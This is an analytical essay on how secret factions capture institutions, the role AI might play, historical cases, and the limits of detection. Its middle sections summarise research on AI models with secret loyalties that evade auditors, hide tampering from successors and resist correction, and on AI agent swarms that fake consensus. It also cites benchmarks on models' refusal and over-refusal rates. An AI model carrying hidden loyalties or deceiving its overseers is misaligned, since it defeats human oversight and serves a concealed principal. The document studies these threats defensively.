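Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes several coordination technologies that Forethought would like people to build, with care. In one, "background networking", each user lets an AI helper read their social media posts, emails and chatbot history and draw up a private profile of what they want. The helpers then search a shared registry for people whose wishes match, and reveal only enough to show whether a contact is worth exploring. People might find business partners or fellow conspirators this way. Forethought thinks early versions are already feasible, but it has no good way to keep states and companies from using the profiles for surveillance without also making it easier for criminals to use them to collude.

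Another tool, confidential monitoring, lets one party verify what it would otherwise have to take on trust. Two parties agree on some questions and hire an AI auditor, which reads all of one party's data, answers the questions and then deletes its copy. A company could prove to an investor that it is solvent without opening its books. A faction could, in principle, have the auditor check that a member had told nobody about it, and no other member would need to read his messages. Forethought warns that confidential tools like this could help price-fixers, crime rings and even coup plotters.

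A faction would have trouble with both tools. A matching service has limited value until many people use it, and a registry big enough to include ten willing conspirators would also include people who would report them. An investigator could register a false wish and see who replied. The auditor can search a member's email but can't monitor his private conversations at home. Whoever runs the auditor could also betray the whole group, much like the hub in Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model. Forethought itself expects confidential monitoring to be technically difficult, because the most useful versions need very high reliability.

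Software that analyses an institution's rules, which Forethought calls "charter tech", looks more useful to a faction in the near term because using it doesn't require people to trust each other. It would read a constitution or a set of bylaws, forecast who will end up with power under those rules, and look for ways to abuse them. Pressler and Patterson did this by hand with the Southern Baptists' bylaws. Forethought accepts that such software could help people capture companies or stage coups if only a few had access to it, and argues for giving it to everyone so that members can repair their own rules. That is sensible, but a faction could find a loophole in an afternoon, and the members may have to wait a year for the meeting that can close it.

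Forethought still favours developing some of these tools, partly because it expects somebody to build them anyway. It also observes that small cliques with clear interests already recognise and act on them more easily than large groups do. If so, easier coordination should help a scattered majority more than a clique. This argument is good when the clique is visible, like a cartel of well-known firms, but weaker when it is hidden, because the majority has no reason to organise against people it believes are acting separately.

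### Software in place of accomplices

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is about the violent or unlawful seizure of states. Its central argument is that if AI systems could do all the work of soldiers, officials and other workers, a leader could replace those people with systems that obey only him. Even a dictator depends on such people, and they can refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. In Grimes's model of leaks, replacing them would reduce the number of people who know the secret towards one.

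Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that this would take AI far more capable than anything then available, including robots that could replace soldiers. They thought the most likely plotters were heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, all of whom already command large organisations. A faction of twenty people in a political party has no such organisation, and although AI agents can do its paperwork, they can't join the party or stand for office. The argument applies better to ministries, where a small group that has reached the top could replace officials who might object. There, AI helps more with completing and protecting a capture than with starting one.

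An AI system with a secret loyalty can also be an accomplice that nobody recognises. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes narrow loyalties, where the system waits for a fixed trigger and then does one fixed thing, from broad ones, where it judges for itself when and how to help its principal, the person it serves. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, report that people can already train such loyalties into models whose inner workings are public, and that these loyalties escape auditors who can only ask the model questions. They also mention a widely deployed model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That could happen without anyone intending it, but a user who didn't look closely would have thought the answers were neutral.

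Davidson and colleagues describe how a secret loyalty could spread. The head of an AI company orders its in-house AI systems to make the next generation of models loyal to him. Those models do the same to their successors, and eventually ministries and armed forces buy the resulting models. By the time a ministry tests them, the tampering may be several generations old, and the models may be helping to hide it.

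*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) sets out what must happen for such a plot to do catastrophic harm. The model has to learn the intended loyalty without also learning broader bad behaviour that gives it away, hide the loyalty from its developers, and be capable enough and deployed in the right places to achieve something for its principal. Banerjee thinks developers have met or nearly met the first requirement, and expects the danger to begin when AI can run AI research without people. If a plotter tampers with a model nine months into a year-long training run, the remaining three months of legitimate training may remove the loyalty unless he has also taught the model to resist correction.

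Banerjee is fairly optimistic about defence. A plotter would probably have to tell an AI system in plain words what he wanted, so investigators could look for that message in the chat logs. Different companies' models are unlikely to share a hidden loyalty, so a government could have them check each other's work. Auditors could also test a model for loyalty to named people. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority suspects worldwide, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes technical insiders at the leading companies.

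The first of these defences is weakest against the suspects who matter most, because the head of a company may control its logs. Banerjee also thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of the rest, which would leave no comparable company to check its models. A list of 25 suspects doesn't help a housing association either, because an auditor who tests a model for loyalty to presidents and chief executives won't think to test it for loyalty to the contractor who installed it.

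For ordinary institutions, the danger depends on which decisions they delegate to software. Velez and colleagues' chatbot barely changed anyone's mind, but a system that ranks applicants for promotion can influence who gets promoted without persuading anyone.

### Swarms that settle in

Fake members are another substitute for accomplices. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* of groups of AI agents that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal in varied words, and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. One operator might run thousands of these agents. Older botnets were easy to spot because they posted the same slogans at the same moments. A swarm could take part in a community's everyday conversation for months before it began to shift that conversation.

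Schroeder and colleagues fear false consensus most. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it independently, and a swarm can supply as many apparently independent voices as its operator wants. Swarms could also harass critics until they withdraw. The administrators of Croatian Wikipedia got rid of opponents by blocking them, which required administrator rights, but a swarm might drive people out of a project before its operator held any post there.

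Schroeder and colleagues call these harms conditional and expect some of them to shrink if people move to smaller communities and more accountable sources. They also cite Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, which was run by people. In that operation, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI would reduce. But the operation may also have reached mostly people who already agreed with it, which cheaper posts would not change.

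Part of the forecast has come true. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recounts how hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated for days without human direction in July 2026, during internal security tests that went wrong. Those agents were working on a technical target and did not have to build relationships with people. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risks in Africa, still described swarms that infiltrate political communities as a plausible scenario. It also noted that experiments have shown how cheaply AI can produce political content, but not what a whole campaign would cost. A faction also needs years of credible participation and, in most institutions, a real person who can meet others when asked.

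### Relationships, refusals and records

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, are more sceptical that AI will help armed groups coordinate. They think it is unlikely to lead to more attacks, or more successful ones, in the near term. They argue that coordination depends on lasting relationships that AI cannot yet replace, such as those behind Iran's network of allied militias, which took four decades to build. Rivalry and ideology also keep groups apart, however easily they can communicate. In the longer term, they consider it a "realistic possibility" that attacks will become both more frequent and more successful, which means a little under even odds on the British intelligence scale they use. They have low confidence in these judgements because nobody has yet seen AI make possible a kind of coordination that was infeasible before.

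Kempkey and colleagues study cooperation between groups, which can be brief. Two militias may exchange weapons for money once and never meet again, whereas members of a faction have to keep a shared secret for years. If AI can't yet create enough trust for joint operations between militias, it seems even less likely to create enough for a faction. Kempkey and colleagues do identify one way AI makes secrecy easier. A plotter can get advice from a chatbot instead of a human mentor, who might be an informer. This mainly helps people who act alone, because a faction that needs votes must eventually talk to the people whose votes it wants.

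AI models may also refuse to help. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on requests from users who wanted to gain power by taking it from someone else. The models refused 23.6 per cent of the requests on average, with a rate of 13.8 per cent when the loser was an individual and 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society. Models would therefore usually agree to help a faction unseat a branch secretary. The requests named no method, so the results don't show how models respond to a user who admits to deceiving fellow members.

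A faction needs only one capable model that cooperates, which makes the average less important than the spread. Across all the kinds of request that Martorell and colleagues tested, the most compliant model refused about 1 per cent and the strictest about 35 per cent. Other tests show similar gaps:

- Hall, in *The Dictatorship Eval*, found in March 2026 that Claude and ChatGPT resisted every direct request for help with authoritarian projects, while Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80 per cent.
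- Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to promote extreme views such as support for terrorism, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any request to persuade.

Stricter refusals would also hinder some people who oppose a capture. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested models on requests to get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by somebody with no right to do so, and the models refused about three-quarters of them. Even when the authority behind the rule was illegitimate, the share of requests that models helped with ranged from 7 to 70 per cent. Members who want to challenge a captured executive may need to break rules that the executive wrote to protect itself, and a model that refused to help them would be helping the faction that had taken control.

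A model would also have no reason to refuse most of a faction's work, since drafting a motion, keeping a list of supporters and writing a candidate's speech are normal activities in any democratic body. Davidson and colleagues make the same point about coups, where misuse can look like ordinary lobbying and may become apparent only over many sessions. They therefore want AI companies to keep and review logs as well as train models to refuse. A faction that let AI track its members' promises and votes would create an archive much like the one the FBI found in the Guardian's Office, but the archive would harm the faction only if someone had a reason and the right to look at it.

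A faction's rivals will have AI too. Davidson and colleagues think a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had access to the same capabilities, since other people could keep it in check. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that the contest would be equal, because honest campaigners won't impersonate people or invent supporters, and social media tends to reward anger over careful argument. Both could be right about different institutions. Shared tools probably help the defenders more in a ministry with an alert audit office, but in a volunteer project where nobody has the job of looking for hidden blocs, the faction may be the only side that uses them.

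### An illustrative estimate

None of these analysts quantifies how much easier covert capture would become. The example below does, using invented figures to show which assumptions matter. It doesn't predict how any real attempt would turn out.

Suppose a secret faction wants to control votes in a body of 10,000 members. About 1,000 members outside the faction usually vote, and they lean slightly against it. By the earlier arithmetic, the faction needs 163 votes. Suppose also that 3 per cent of the members, or 300 people, are sympathisers, meaning that they would join the faction if asked.

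The faction vets everybody from a distance and approaches those who seem suitable. With rough vetting, it identifies 70 per cent of the sympathisers and rules out 90 per cent of the others. Its list then contains 210 sympathisers and 970 other people, or 4.6 non-sympathisers for every sympathiser. By the time it has found its 163 recruits, it will have approached about 750 people who are not sympathisers.

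With accurate vetting, the faction recognises 90 per cent of sympathisers and rules out 99 per cent of the others. Its list contains 270 sympathisers and 97 other people, or only 0.36 wrong names for each right one. To find 163 recruits, the faction now has to approach about 59 people who are not sympathisers.

Suppose also that 1 per cent of the people wrongly approached report it, each independently of the rest. This figure is a guess, since nobody seems to have measured the real one. With w wrong approaches and a reporting rate of q:

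chance of no report = (1 − q)^w

With rough vetting, the plan leads to 7.5 expected reports and has a less than 0.1 per cent chance of producing none, so discovery is almost certain. Accurate vetting lowers the expected number to 0.6 and raises the chance of no reports to 56 per cent.

Automating the conversations helps the faction much less than accurate vetting does. If each approach takes a trusted member five hours, the 916 approaches made under rough vetting take about 4,600 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work. AI agents could hold those conversations for about $2,750 in total, at $3 each, the highest price that Jabarian and Henkel estimated for an AI job interview. This would save a great deal of time and trusted labour, but there would still be about 750 wrong approaches and 7.5 expected reports. With accurate vetting, people could hold all the conversations themselves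 in about 1,100 hours, and the number of expected reports would fall by 92 per cent.

### Which assumptions reverse the result

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption changed | Wrong approaches, rough vetting | Wrong approaches, accurate vetting | Chance of no report, rough vetting | Chance of no report, accurate vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
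| None | 753 | 59 | Under 0.1% | 56% |
| 0.1% of those wrongly approached report it | 753 | 59 | 47% | 94% |
| 5% of those wrongly approached report it | 753 | 59 | Under 0.1% | 5% |
| 1% of recruits report it too | 753 | 59 | Under 0.1% | 11% |
| 10% of members sympathise | 210 | 16 | 12% | 85% |
| 2% of members sympathise | Too few recruits | 89 | Too few recruits | 41% |
| 1% of members sympathise | Too few recruits | Too few recruits | Too few recruits | Too few recruits |
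| The faction needs 63 people | 291 | 23 | 5% | 80% |
| The faction needs 15 people | 69 | 5 | 50% | 95% |

The reporting rate can reverse the result in either direction. Above about 1.2 per cent, even the accurate faction will probably face a report. Below about 0.09 per cent, or one person in 1,100, rough vetting gives a faction better than even odds of avoiding one, so it could rely on cheap messages after all. The result also depends on how often officials act on reports. If they follow up only one in ten, a reporting rate of 1 per cent is no more dangerous to the faction than a rate of 0.1 per cent would be if they followed up every report. One in ten is not an absurdly low figure, since Labour's executive failed to act on Underhill's evidence for years.

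The share of members who sympathise limits how many the faction can recruit, however many messages it sends. If 1 per cent sympathise, there are only 100 potential recruits, so the faction can't reach 163 votes even if it finds them all. With 2 per cent there are 200, but rough vetting finds only 140. In the original example, rough vetting finds 210, so the plan fails if more than about a fifth of them have second thoughts. A popular cause has many more potential recruits and needs less accurate vetting. If 30 per cent of members would join, rough vetting produces only 54 wrong approaches and a 58 per cent chance of no report, about as good as accurate vetting achieves with 3 per cent.

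Nearly all the benefit of better accuracy comes from ruling out people who would refuse, because they outnumber those who would join by 32 to one. If the faction recognises 90 per cent of sympathisers instead of 70, but still rules out only 90 per cent of the others, it makes 586 wrong approaches and has a 0.3 per cent chance of avoiding a report. If it still recognises only 70 per cent of sympathisers but rules out 99 per cent of the others, it makes 75 wrong approaches and has a 47 per cent chance. Nobody has shown that AI can rule out 99 per cent of unsuitable people when the trait is this rare and private. The tests of AI on job applicants, political leanings and lies measured different things, and AI did poorly at detecting lies.

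The estimate also favours the faction by assuming that all its recruits are loyal. If 1 per cent of them are informers like Gregory in Blackburn, the accurate faction's chance of no report drops from 56 to 11 per cent, because it has nearly three times as many recruits as wrong approaches. Even a faction that made almost no wrong approaches would still need the recruits. Once recruited, the 163 members have to keep quiet, and at the FBI-laboratory leak rate in Grimes's model they have a 68 per cent chance of doing so for ten years. Combined with the 56 per cent chance of getting through recruitment, this gives the faction about a 38 per cent chance of avoiding both a report and a leak, and it would still have to win its votes.

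### Fake members and appointed posts

However good its vetting is, a faction still needs 163 votes. It can recruit fewer people only by inventing members or by finding a decision that needs fewer votes. If an online project lets anyone with an email address vote, one operator could supply 100 of the votes with sock puppets and recruit only 63 real people. With accurate vetting, that raises the chance that nobody reports the operator from 56 to 80 per cent. If all 163 voters are fake, the operator approaches nobody, so the estimate no longer applies and the risk of exposure depends on whether the project can detect fake voters. A union whose members work together in a factory would notice 100 invented colleagues, because nobody would have met them.

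In bodies that fill posts by appointment, a faction can be as small as the Syrian Military Committee, which had fifteen or so members. If a faction needs only fifteen recruits from the 10,000, it makes 69 wrong approaches with rough vetting, but still has a 50 per cent chance that nobody reports it. With accurate vetting, the chance is 95 per cent. Needing fifteen recruits instead of 163 therefore helps a faction with rough vetting almost as much as accurate vetting helps a faction that needs 163.

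The fifteen do have to be in the right places. At a base rate of 3 per cent, a personnel office with 40 staff would contain about one sympathiser. A faction can't gain control of that office by recruiting the sympathisers already there, so it has to get its own people transferred in or win over the official who decides on transfers. A transfer needs a vacancy, which better messages and better vetting don't create, and outsiders may wait years for one. Jadid got control of the Syrian personnel bureau because his group had just helped to overthrow the government.

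## How hidden factions were found, and who was wrongly accused

People who turn down a faction's approach can expose it, but so can defectors, leaked papers, and strangers who come across evidence while looking for something else. The years in the table run roughly from each group's founding or first entry to its first serious exposure.

| Group | What revealed it | Years hidden | What the institution did |
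|---|---|---|---|
| Militant in the Labour Party | Internal document, quoted in an official's report | 11 | Nothing effective for seven more years |
| Communist leaders in the CIO | Resolutions that followed Moscow's changes of line | 10 to 15 | Expelled 11 unions |
| Santamaria's Movement | Denunciation by Labor's leader | 13 | Acted within months, and split |
| Syria's Military Committee | Member who fell out with the others | 4 to 6 | Party leaders knew but had too few soldiers |
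| Broederbond | Prime minister's speech, later leaked papers | About 15 | Banned public servants from it in 1944, then lifted the ban |
| P2 | List seized during a fraud investigation | At least 7 | Government fell, parliament held an inquiry |
| Gülen network | Police chief's book | Up to 40 | Arrested the author, turned on the network after 2013 |
| Operation Snow White | Night librarian, then a defector | Under 2 | FBI searches and prosecutions |
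| XZ Utils attacker | Engineer puzzled by slow logins | 2.5 | Developers removed the backdoor at once |
| Croatian Wikipedia administrators | Newspaper reports | At least 2 | Nothing effective for seven more years |
| North Korean worker at KnowBe4 | Malware on a new laptop | Under 1 | Acted at once |

Progressive Labor and the Southern Baptist conservatives are missing because they worked mostly in the open.

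Routine checks exposed only one of the eleven, the worker at KnowBe4, and only after the firm's hiring checks had missed him. An employer can compare a false identity with records of the real person, but no such record exists for a hidden loyalty, and Wolfe, the Scientologist typist, joined the tax office under his own name. Former insiders did far more than screening did to expose the Syrian, South African and Turkish networks. Luck helped expose P2, Snow White and XZ.

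Institutions often took years to act after a hidden faction was discovered. Labour and Wikipedia's editors each took seven years to act effectively, and nine years passed between Hertzog's speech about the Broederbond and Smuts's ban. Better detection would not have shortened those delays. Labour's executive, for example, had already failed to act on a report it was given.

### The electricians' ballot papers

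In Britain's Electrical Trades Union, members had to prove a fraud themselves. Only about 1 per cent of the union's roughly 240,000 members were Communists, according to The Press' *Communist Influence Strong In U.K. Union* (1961), but Communists held its top posts. They had earned much of their support by fighting for higher pay and backing strikes that other unions' leaders disowned. They also benefited from low turnout, since only about 38,000 people voted in the election that went to court.

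By the bloc arithmetic, 2,400 Communists could almost always outvote 36,000 indifferent colleagues. If those colleagues leaned 55 to 45 against them, the Communists would need about 4,000 members to do the same. Opinion in the union was turning against the Communists after Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956. Two prominent members, Les Cannon and Frank Chapple, left the Communist Party at about that time. According to the Spectator's *The Impact of Hungary* (1961), the later lawsuit could not have succeeded without their knowledge of the party's methods.

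Suspicious figures had been public since January 1956, when the Daily Telegraph compared results from different branches. Turnout in one branch fell from 76 per cent to 12 per cent between two contests a few months apart. The union blamed shift work for such swings and accused its critics of a witch-hunt. In 1957 it disqualified eight branches in an election for the executive and declared that Cannon had lost by 572 votes. The union's president, Frank Foulkes, promised on television to publish the figures, but never did. They came out at the trial in 1961, and Cannon would have won by 34 votes if no branch had been disqualified. The disqualifications seem to have followed the rules, but the leaders enforced those rules selectively.

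In 1958 the vote counters at the Jarrow branch noticed that 61 of 63 postal ballots had identical stamps and postmarks. All 61 were for the branch secretary, a Communist. The union cancelled the branch's votes, blamed nobody for the ballots, and brought a disciplinary charge against one of the counters for talking to The Times.

In December 1959 the Communist general secretary, Frank Haxell, officially beat John Byrne by 19,611 votes to 18,577. The union had thrown out the results of 109 branches, and 106 of them had favoured Byrne. The Spectator's *To the Post* describes how the executive approved the result by 8 votes to 3 before Chapple could finish asking for the details. Byrne and Chapple sued. The main evidence at the trial was physical:

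- Head office had ordered 26,833 more ballot papers than the branches needed, and the office manager had collected them from a London railway station.
- In Southampton, completed ballots came back by post before the branch secretary's mailing could have reached anyone.
- In Preston, somebody had changed 101 votes for Haxell to 191.
- Dozens of branches said they had posted their results on time, but the union produced envelopes with late postmarks. Cannon sorted these by place and found that the dates followed a route. Five towns from Peterborough to Doncaster had the postmark of 30 December, and five from Barnsley to Bishop Auckland had that of the 31st, as if one person had driven north with a bundle of envelopes.

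The union's barrister fairly objected to the last point, saying that a cheat with a car could have cancelled more of Byrne's votes with fewer stops. The judge, Rodger Winn, gave the route only some weight, but he still found envelope-switching proved beyond reasonable doubt in 27 of the 40 cases he examined. He held that five officials had conspired and that Byrne had really won by at least 1,150 votes. He did not find fraud proved in earlier elections, or say that the Communist Party's headquarters had ordered it.

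In *The ETU and the Communist Party*, Graham Stevenson, a Communist and retired union official, disputes the verdict. He argues that Winn misread Haxell, who was evasive about where he had been that Christmas because he was hiding an affair. That may well be true, and it is a good reason not to judge a witness's honesty by his manner. But the early ballots in Southampton were suspicious regardless of why Haxell was evasive. The union had also conceded on the first day of the trial that the election was invalid, and Stevenson accepts that some activists inflated votes. He also attacks the official history of MI5 for claiming that eavesdropping at party headquarters had revealed Byrne's victory. MI5 has released no recording, so the claim adds little to the evidence from the trial.

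Winn declared Byrne general secretary. The federation of British unions and the Labour Party moved to expel the union that September, while its old leaders still controlled the executive. Their opponents soon claimed to have won eight of the executive's 11 seats, according to the news report *Election in Union*. Winn had no power to order supervised elections. The Spectator's *And Now* complained that he had to settle for a promise that accountants would check the count at head office, where they could not see a branch secretary keeping spare ballot papers.

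Byrne's lawyers had to prove that somebody had tampered with an election, and they could do that with postmarks and printers' orders. They did not have to prove that anyone held secret beliefs, because the leaders' party membership was public. Even so, five years passed between the Telegraph's articles and the judgment.

### The arithmetic of screening everyone

A search for disloyal people catches many more innocent people than a search for forged ballots does. Suppose 163 of an institution's 10,000 members belong to a secret faction, and a test detects 90 per cent of them.

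| Hidden members | Share of innocent people the test clears | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 163 | 90% | 147 | 984 |
| 163 | 99% | 147 | 98 |
| 15 | 99% | 14 | 100 |
| None | 99% | 0 | 100 |

Of the people flagged, 87 per cent are innocent with the weaker test and 40 per cent with the stronger one. A test would have to clear about 99.92 per cent of innocent people for 95 per cent of those it flags to be guilty, and no method of judging loyalty comes close to that. The last row is the most worrying, because an institution with no faction would still get a list of 100 suspects. Leaders who already believed in a plot would probably take the list as proof.

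A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If each test correctly identifies 90 per cent of the hidden members and clears 90 per cent of the innocent, and investigators flag only people who fail both, they correctly flag 132 hidden members and wrongly flag 98 innocent people. They lose this benefit when both tests use the same evidence, for instance when two witnesses repeat the same rumour.

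A list with these errors could still help investigators decide whose expenses or ballot returns to examine, but it is far too unreliable to justify dismissing anyone.

### American loyalty boards

In March 1947 President Harry Truman ordered loyalty checks on civilian federal employees and job applicants. The FBI compared their names with its files, and loyalty boards heard the doubtful cases. The boards could hold against a person any "sympathetic association" with an organisation on the attorney general's list. Historians usually estimate that between 1947 and 1956 the government screened about 5 million people and dismissed about 2,700, and that about 12,000 resigned.

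Nobody can calculate an error rate from these figures, because nobody knows how many of the 2,700 were disloyal. The resignations are even harder to interpret, since people might have left because they were guilty, frightened or merely fed up. The accused often could not learn who had informed on them. Dorothy Bailey lost her job on the word of informants whom even the board could not identify. Her dismissal stood because the Supreme Court split 4 to 4 on her case in 1951.

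Soviet agents had worked in the government. But Seth Richardson, who chaired the programme's review board, told senators in 1950 that its checks had not found a single case of espionage. Defectors such as Elizabeth Bentley named many agents. Decoded Soviet telegrams led the FBI to others, including Judith Coplon, who worked at the Justice Department until her arrest in 1949.

### A messaging app as proof of guilt

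After the coup attempt of July 2016, Turkey's government set out to remove Fethullah Gülen's followers from public jobs. One decree that September dismissed 50,875 civil servants, more than half of them from the education ministry, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). Reuters' *Turkey to review 11,480 cases linked to app used by coup suspects* (2017) reported that by the end of 2017 the authorities had suspended or dismissed about 150,000 people and jailed more than 50,000 pending trial.

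Prosecutors relied heavily on ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. Turkish intelligence had obtained data from its server in Lithuania, and officials reported that almost all the messages they deciphered concerned the movement's business. They also said that 5,922 of the 8,723 people charged with belonging to its secret network in the police had used the app. If all those charges were sound, ByLock use would have identified 68 per cent of the network. But some of the charges may have come from the ByLock list, which would make the app look like a more accurate test of membership than it was.

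The list also had serious errors. In December 2017 prosecutors removed 11,480 people from it, nearly 9 per cent of the 129,862 users listed that spring. Another app, which gave prayer times and played music, had connected their phones to ByLock's server without their knowledge. DW reported that Ankara's chief prosecutor said he would ask for the release of nearly 1,000 prisoners unless there was other evidence against them. Emre İper, a newspaper's accountant, was among those removed from the list. Bianet reported that he had spent 266 days in custody despite two expert reports in his favour.

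The corrections covered only phones that had never really used ByLock. The list did not show which actual users were followers discussing prayer meetings and which were officers plotting a coup. Turkish courts largely ignored this difference. Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a schoolteacher, went to prison mainly on evidence that he had used ByLock, which he denied. The supporting evidence was his account at a bank linked to the movement and his membership of a trade union and an association.

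In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had violated his rights. The court's *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023) sets out the findings. The judges held by 11 votes to 6 that he had been punished without a proper basis in law, because Turkish courts had treated ByLock users as guilty almost automatically, without establishing that each one had the intent the crime required. They held by 16 to 1 that his trial was unfair, because he had no proper chance to test the data. They agreed unanimously that the Turkish courts had wrongly used his union membership to support the conviction. About 8,500 similar applications were waiting at the court, according to its *Judgment concerning Türkiye* (2023). Euronews (2023) reported that Turkey's justice minister said the court should not re-examine evidence that Turkish judges had found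 sufficient.

Turkey had good reason to investigate, since much of the evidence for a secret network in its police and courts is strong. That evidence made it easy to believe the whole list of names, though thousands of them did not belong on it.

### The Birmingham letter

In late 2013 someone anonymously sent Birmingham City Council a copy of a letter that seemed to be from one Muslim activist to another. The letter, which was probably a fake, described a plan called "Trojan Horse" to take over state schools by stirring up parents, installing friendly governors and driving out head teachers. Such a plan would be covert capture in almost every detail.

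Its publication in 2014 led to several inquiries, whose findings differed. Peter Clarke, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, reported to the government that people had coordinated to impose an intolerant religious ethos on some schools. Ian Kershaw, who investigated for the council, found improper behaviour by some governors but no conspiracy to promote extremism. In 2015 the House of Commons education committee concluded that the inquiries had found no evidence of extremism, apart from one incident, and no evidence of a sustained plot.

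The disciplinary cases against teachers then collapsed. In 2016 the High Court overturned lifetime bans on two of them because the other side had not disclosed relevant evidence. In May 2017 a professional panel stopped the main case, against five senior staff, because the government's lawyers had not disclosed statements witnesses gave to Clarke. The five had by then been under suspicion for three years, and they never got a verdict on the allegations.

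Some governors had bullied head teachers, and the authorities could have dealt with that as misconduct. The theory of a plot was much harder to test, because friends who share a faith will recruit one another as governors and want similar things from a school whether or not they have a secret plan. The letter encouraged people to see each friendship as evidence of a plot.

### What AI can detect

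Researchers who use software to find coordinated groups face the same problem. Most of their work concerns social media, where they can compare thousands of accounts by what they post and when. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) point out in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* that the usual methods return a tightly linked group from any data, even when every account acts independently. For example, *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) labels accounts in data from Britain's 2019 election "coordinated" if they are connected by the top 1 per cent of similarity scores, a rule that will always select some accounts.

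Iannucci and colleagues instead ask how surprising each pair's timing would be if the two accounts were independent. They turn the answer into a score that averages 0 for independent pairs, and coordination raises the average within the group to some higher value, μ. For a fairly small group of k accounts among n, no method can reliably detect that the group exists if μ is below about:

√(2 ln(n/k)/(k − 1))

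For 163 accounts among 10,000, this limit is about 0.23, and for 15 accounts it is about 0.96. The smaller group can therefore coordinate about four times as visibly before anyone can detect it. Factions that capture a personnel office are small, so this kind of search is worst at finding some of the most dangerous ones. Combining four independent kinds of behaviour with equally strong signals would halve the limit.

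Iannucci and colleagues tested their method on 26 known influence operations and matched the official lists of accounts better than earlier work. But the results depended heavily on what they counted as normal behaviour, such as a burst of replies to a popular post. Their search methods also found significantly dense groups even when they failed to recover the real operation.

AI-written text makes detection harder still. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, planted AI-written campaigns among 1.07 million real messages from 195 Telegram channels, so they knew which messages belonged to a campaign. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once a campaign reworded its messages, staggered them or left out the links. Comparing the meaning of messages still exposed loud campaigns, even across languages, but not quiet ones. False alarms were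 also more common for some political viewpoints than for others. If a party used such a tool, one honest wing could face far more suspicion than another.

Campaigns that employ real people can be especially hard to detect. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) compared how much accounts' behaviour varied over time. Accounts in one Chinese operation differed markedly from ordinary users, but the difference was much smaller in some other campaigns, including one in Uganda.

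A test on academic peer review comes closer to an ordinary institution. Reviewers at computer science conferences bid for the papers they want to assess, and some secretly agree to bid for one another's. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) tested existing fraud-detection methods on two realistic sets of bids. In one of them, colluders who escaped detection were assigned up to 30 per cent of the other colluders' papers. Colluding reviewers, like members of a faction, are real people using the institution's own procedures, and an honest specialist might bid for the same papers.

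Voting records have the same weakness. Suppose a union publishes how each delegate voted on 20 motions. Two honest allies who agree nine times in ten have a 12 per cent chance of matching on all 20. A hundred such allies form 4,950 pairs, and about 600 of those pairs would have identical records without any secret agreement. Their records would look damning if compared with random voting, because two delegates who vote at random have only about one chance in a million of matching every time. A sudden joint reversal is better evidence, which is why the CIO's prosecutors compared resolutions with Moscow's changes of line. But honest people may also change their minds together when the news changes. In a secret ballot, investigators have no individual votes to compare.

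In *Network Detection Theory and Performance*, Smith, Senne and colleagues (2013) distinguish following a known suspect's contacts from searching a whole population for suspicious patterns. They warn that pattern searches work poorly for rare and varied threats, and that a wrong model can produce too many false positives and erode civil liberties. Past discoveries support them. Italian magistrates found P2 by following Sindona's contacts, and the FBI uncovered Snow White after catching one man with a false ID card.

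Once investigators have a specific lead, AI could still help by reading thousands of documents or matching dates and payments. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 RUSI commentary, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer suggest that AI might also find warning signs of disloyal staff that people have missed. But they acknowledge that security staff struggle to identify valid signs. Without reliable examples of disloyal behaviour, developers would have little to train such a system on and no good way to check its answers.

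### Detection in the hands of the leadership

An institution's current leaders are best placed to run these tools because they control its records, but they may themselves belong to the faction. Byrne's supporters shared information, agreed on candidates and campaigned together against Haxell, so software that looked for blocs would have picked them out if Haxell's head office had used it.

The electricians' leaders punished opponents without any software. In 1958 Cannon saw a branch secretary bring a bag of ballot envelopes to the count. Few had postmarks, and Cannon demanded an investigation. The union cleared the secretary, convicted Cannon of bringing discredit on a member, and barred him from office for five years. When critics asked for an inquiry, the executive appointed its own members and officials to run it, and they found no evidence of Communist interference.

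An AI review of members' messages would have given those leaders a longer list of opponents to act against and a technical-sounding reason to do it. The false positives might have suited them, because leaders who want to remove critics have little reason to care whether the critics belong to a secret faction.

Using software to look for irregular ballots would be much safer than using it to look for disloyal members. A program could compare turnout, postmarks and printers' orders across all 700 of the union's branches and flag the pattern that Cannon found by hand, without guessing anyone's beliefs. But someone outside the leadership would need access to the records. Head office held the envelopes, and Cannon could sort them only because Byrne's lawyers had obtained them for the lawsuit.

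## Rules that made capture harder

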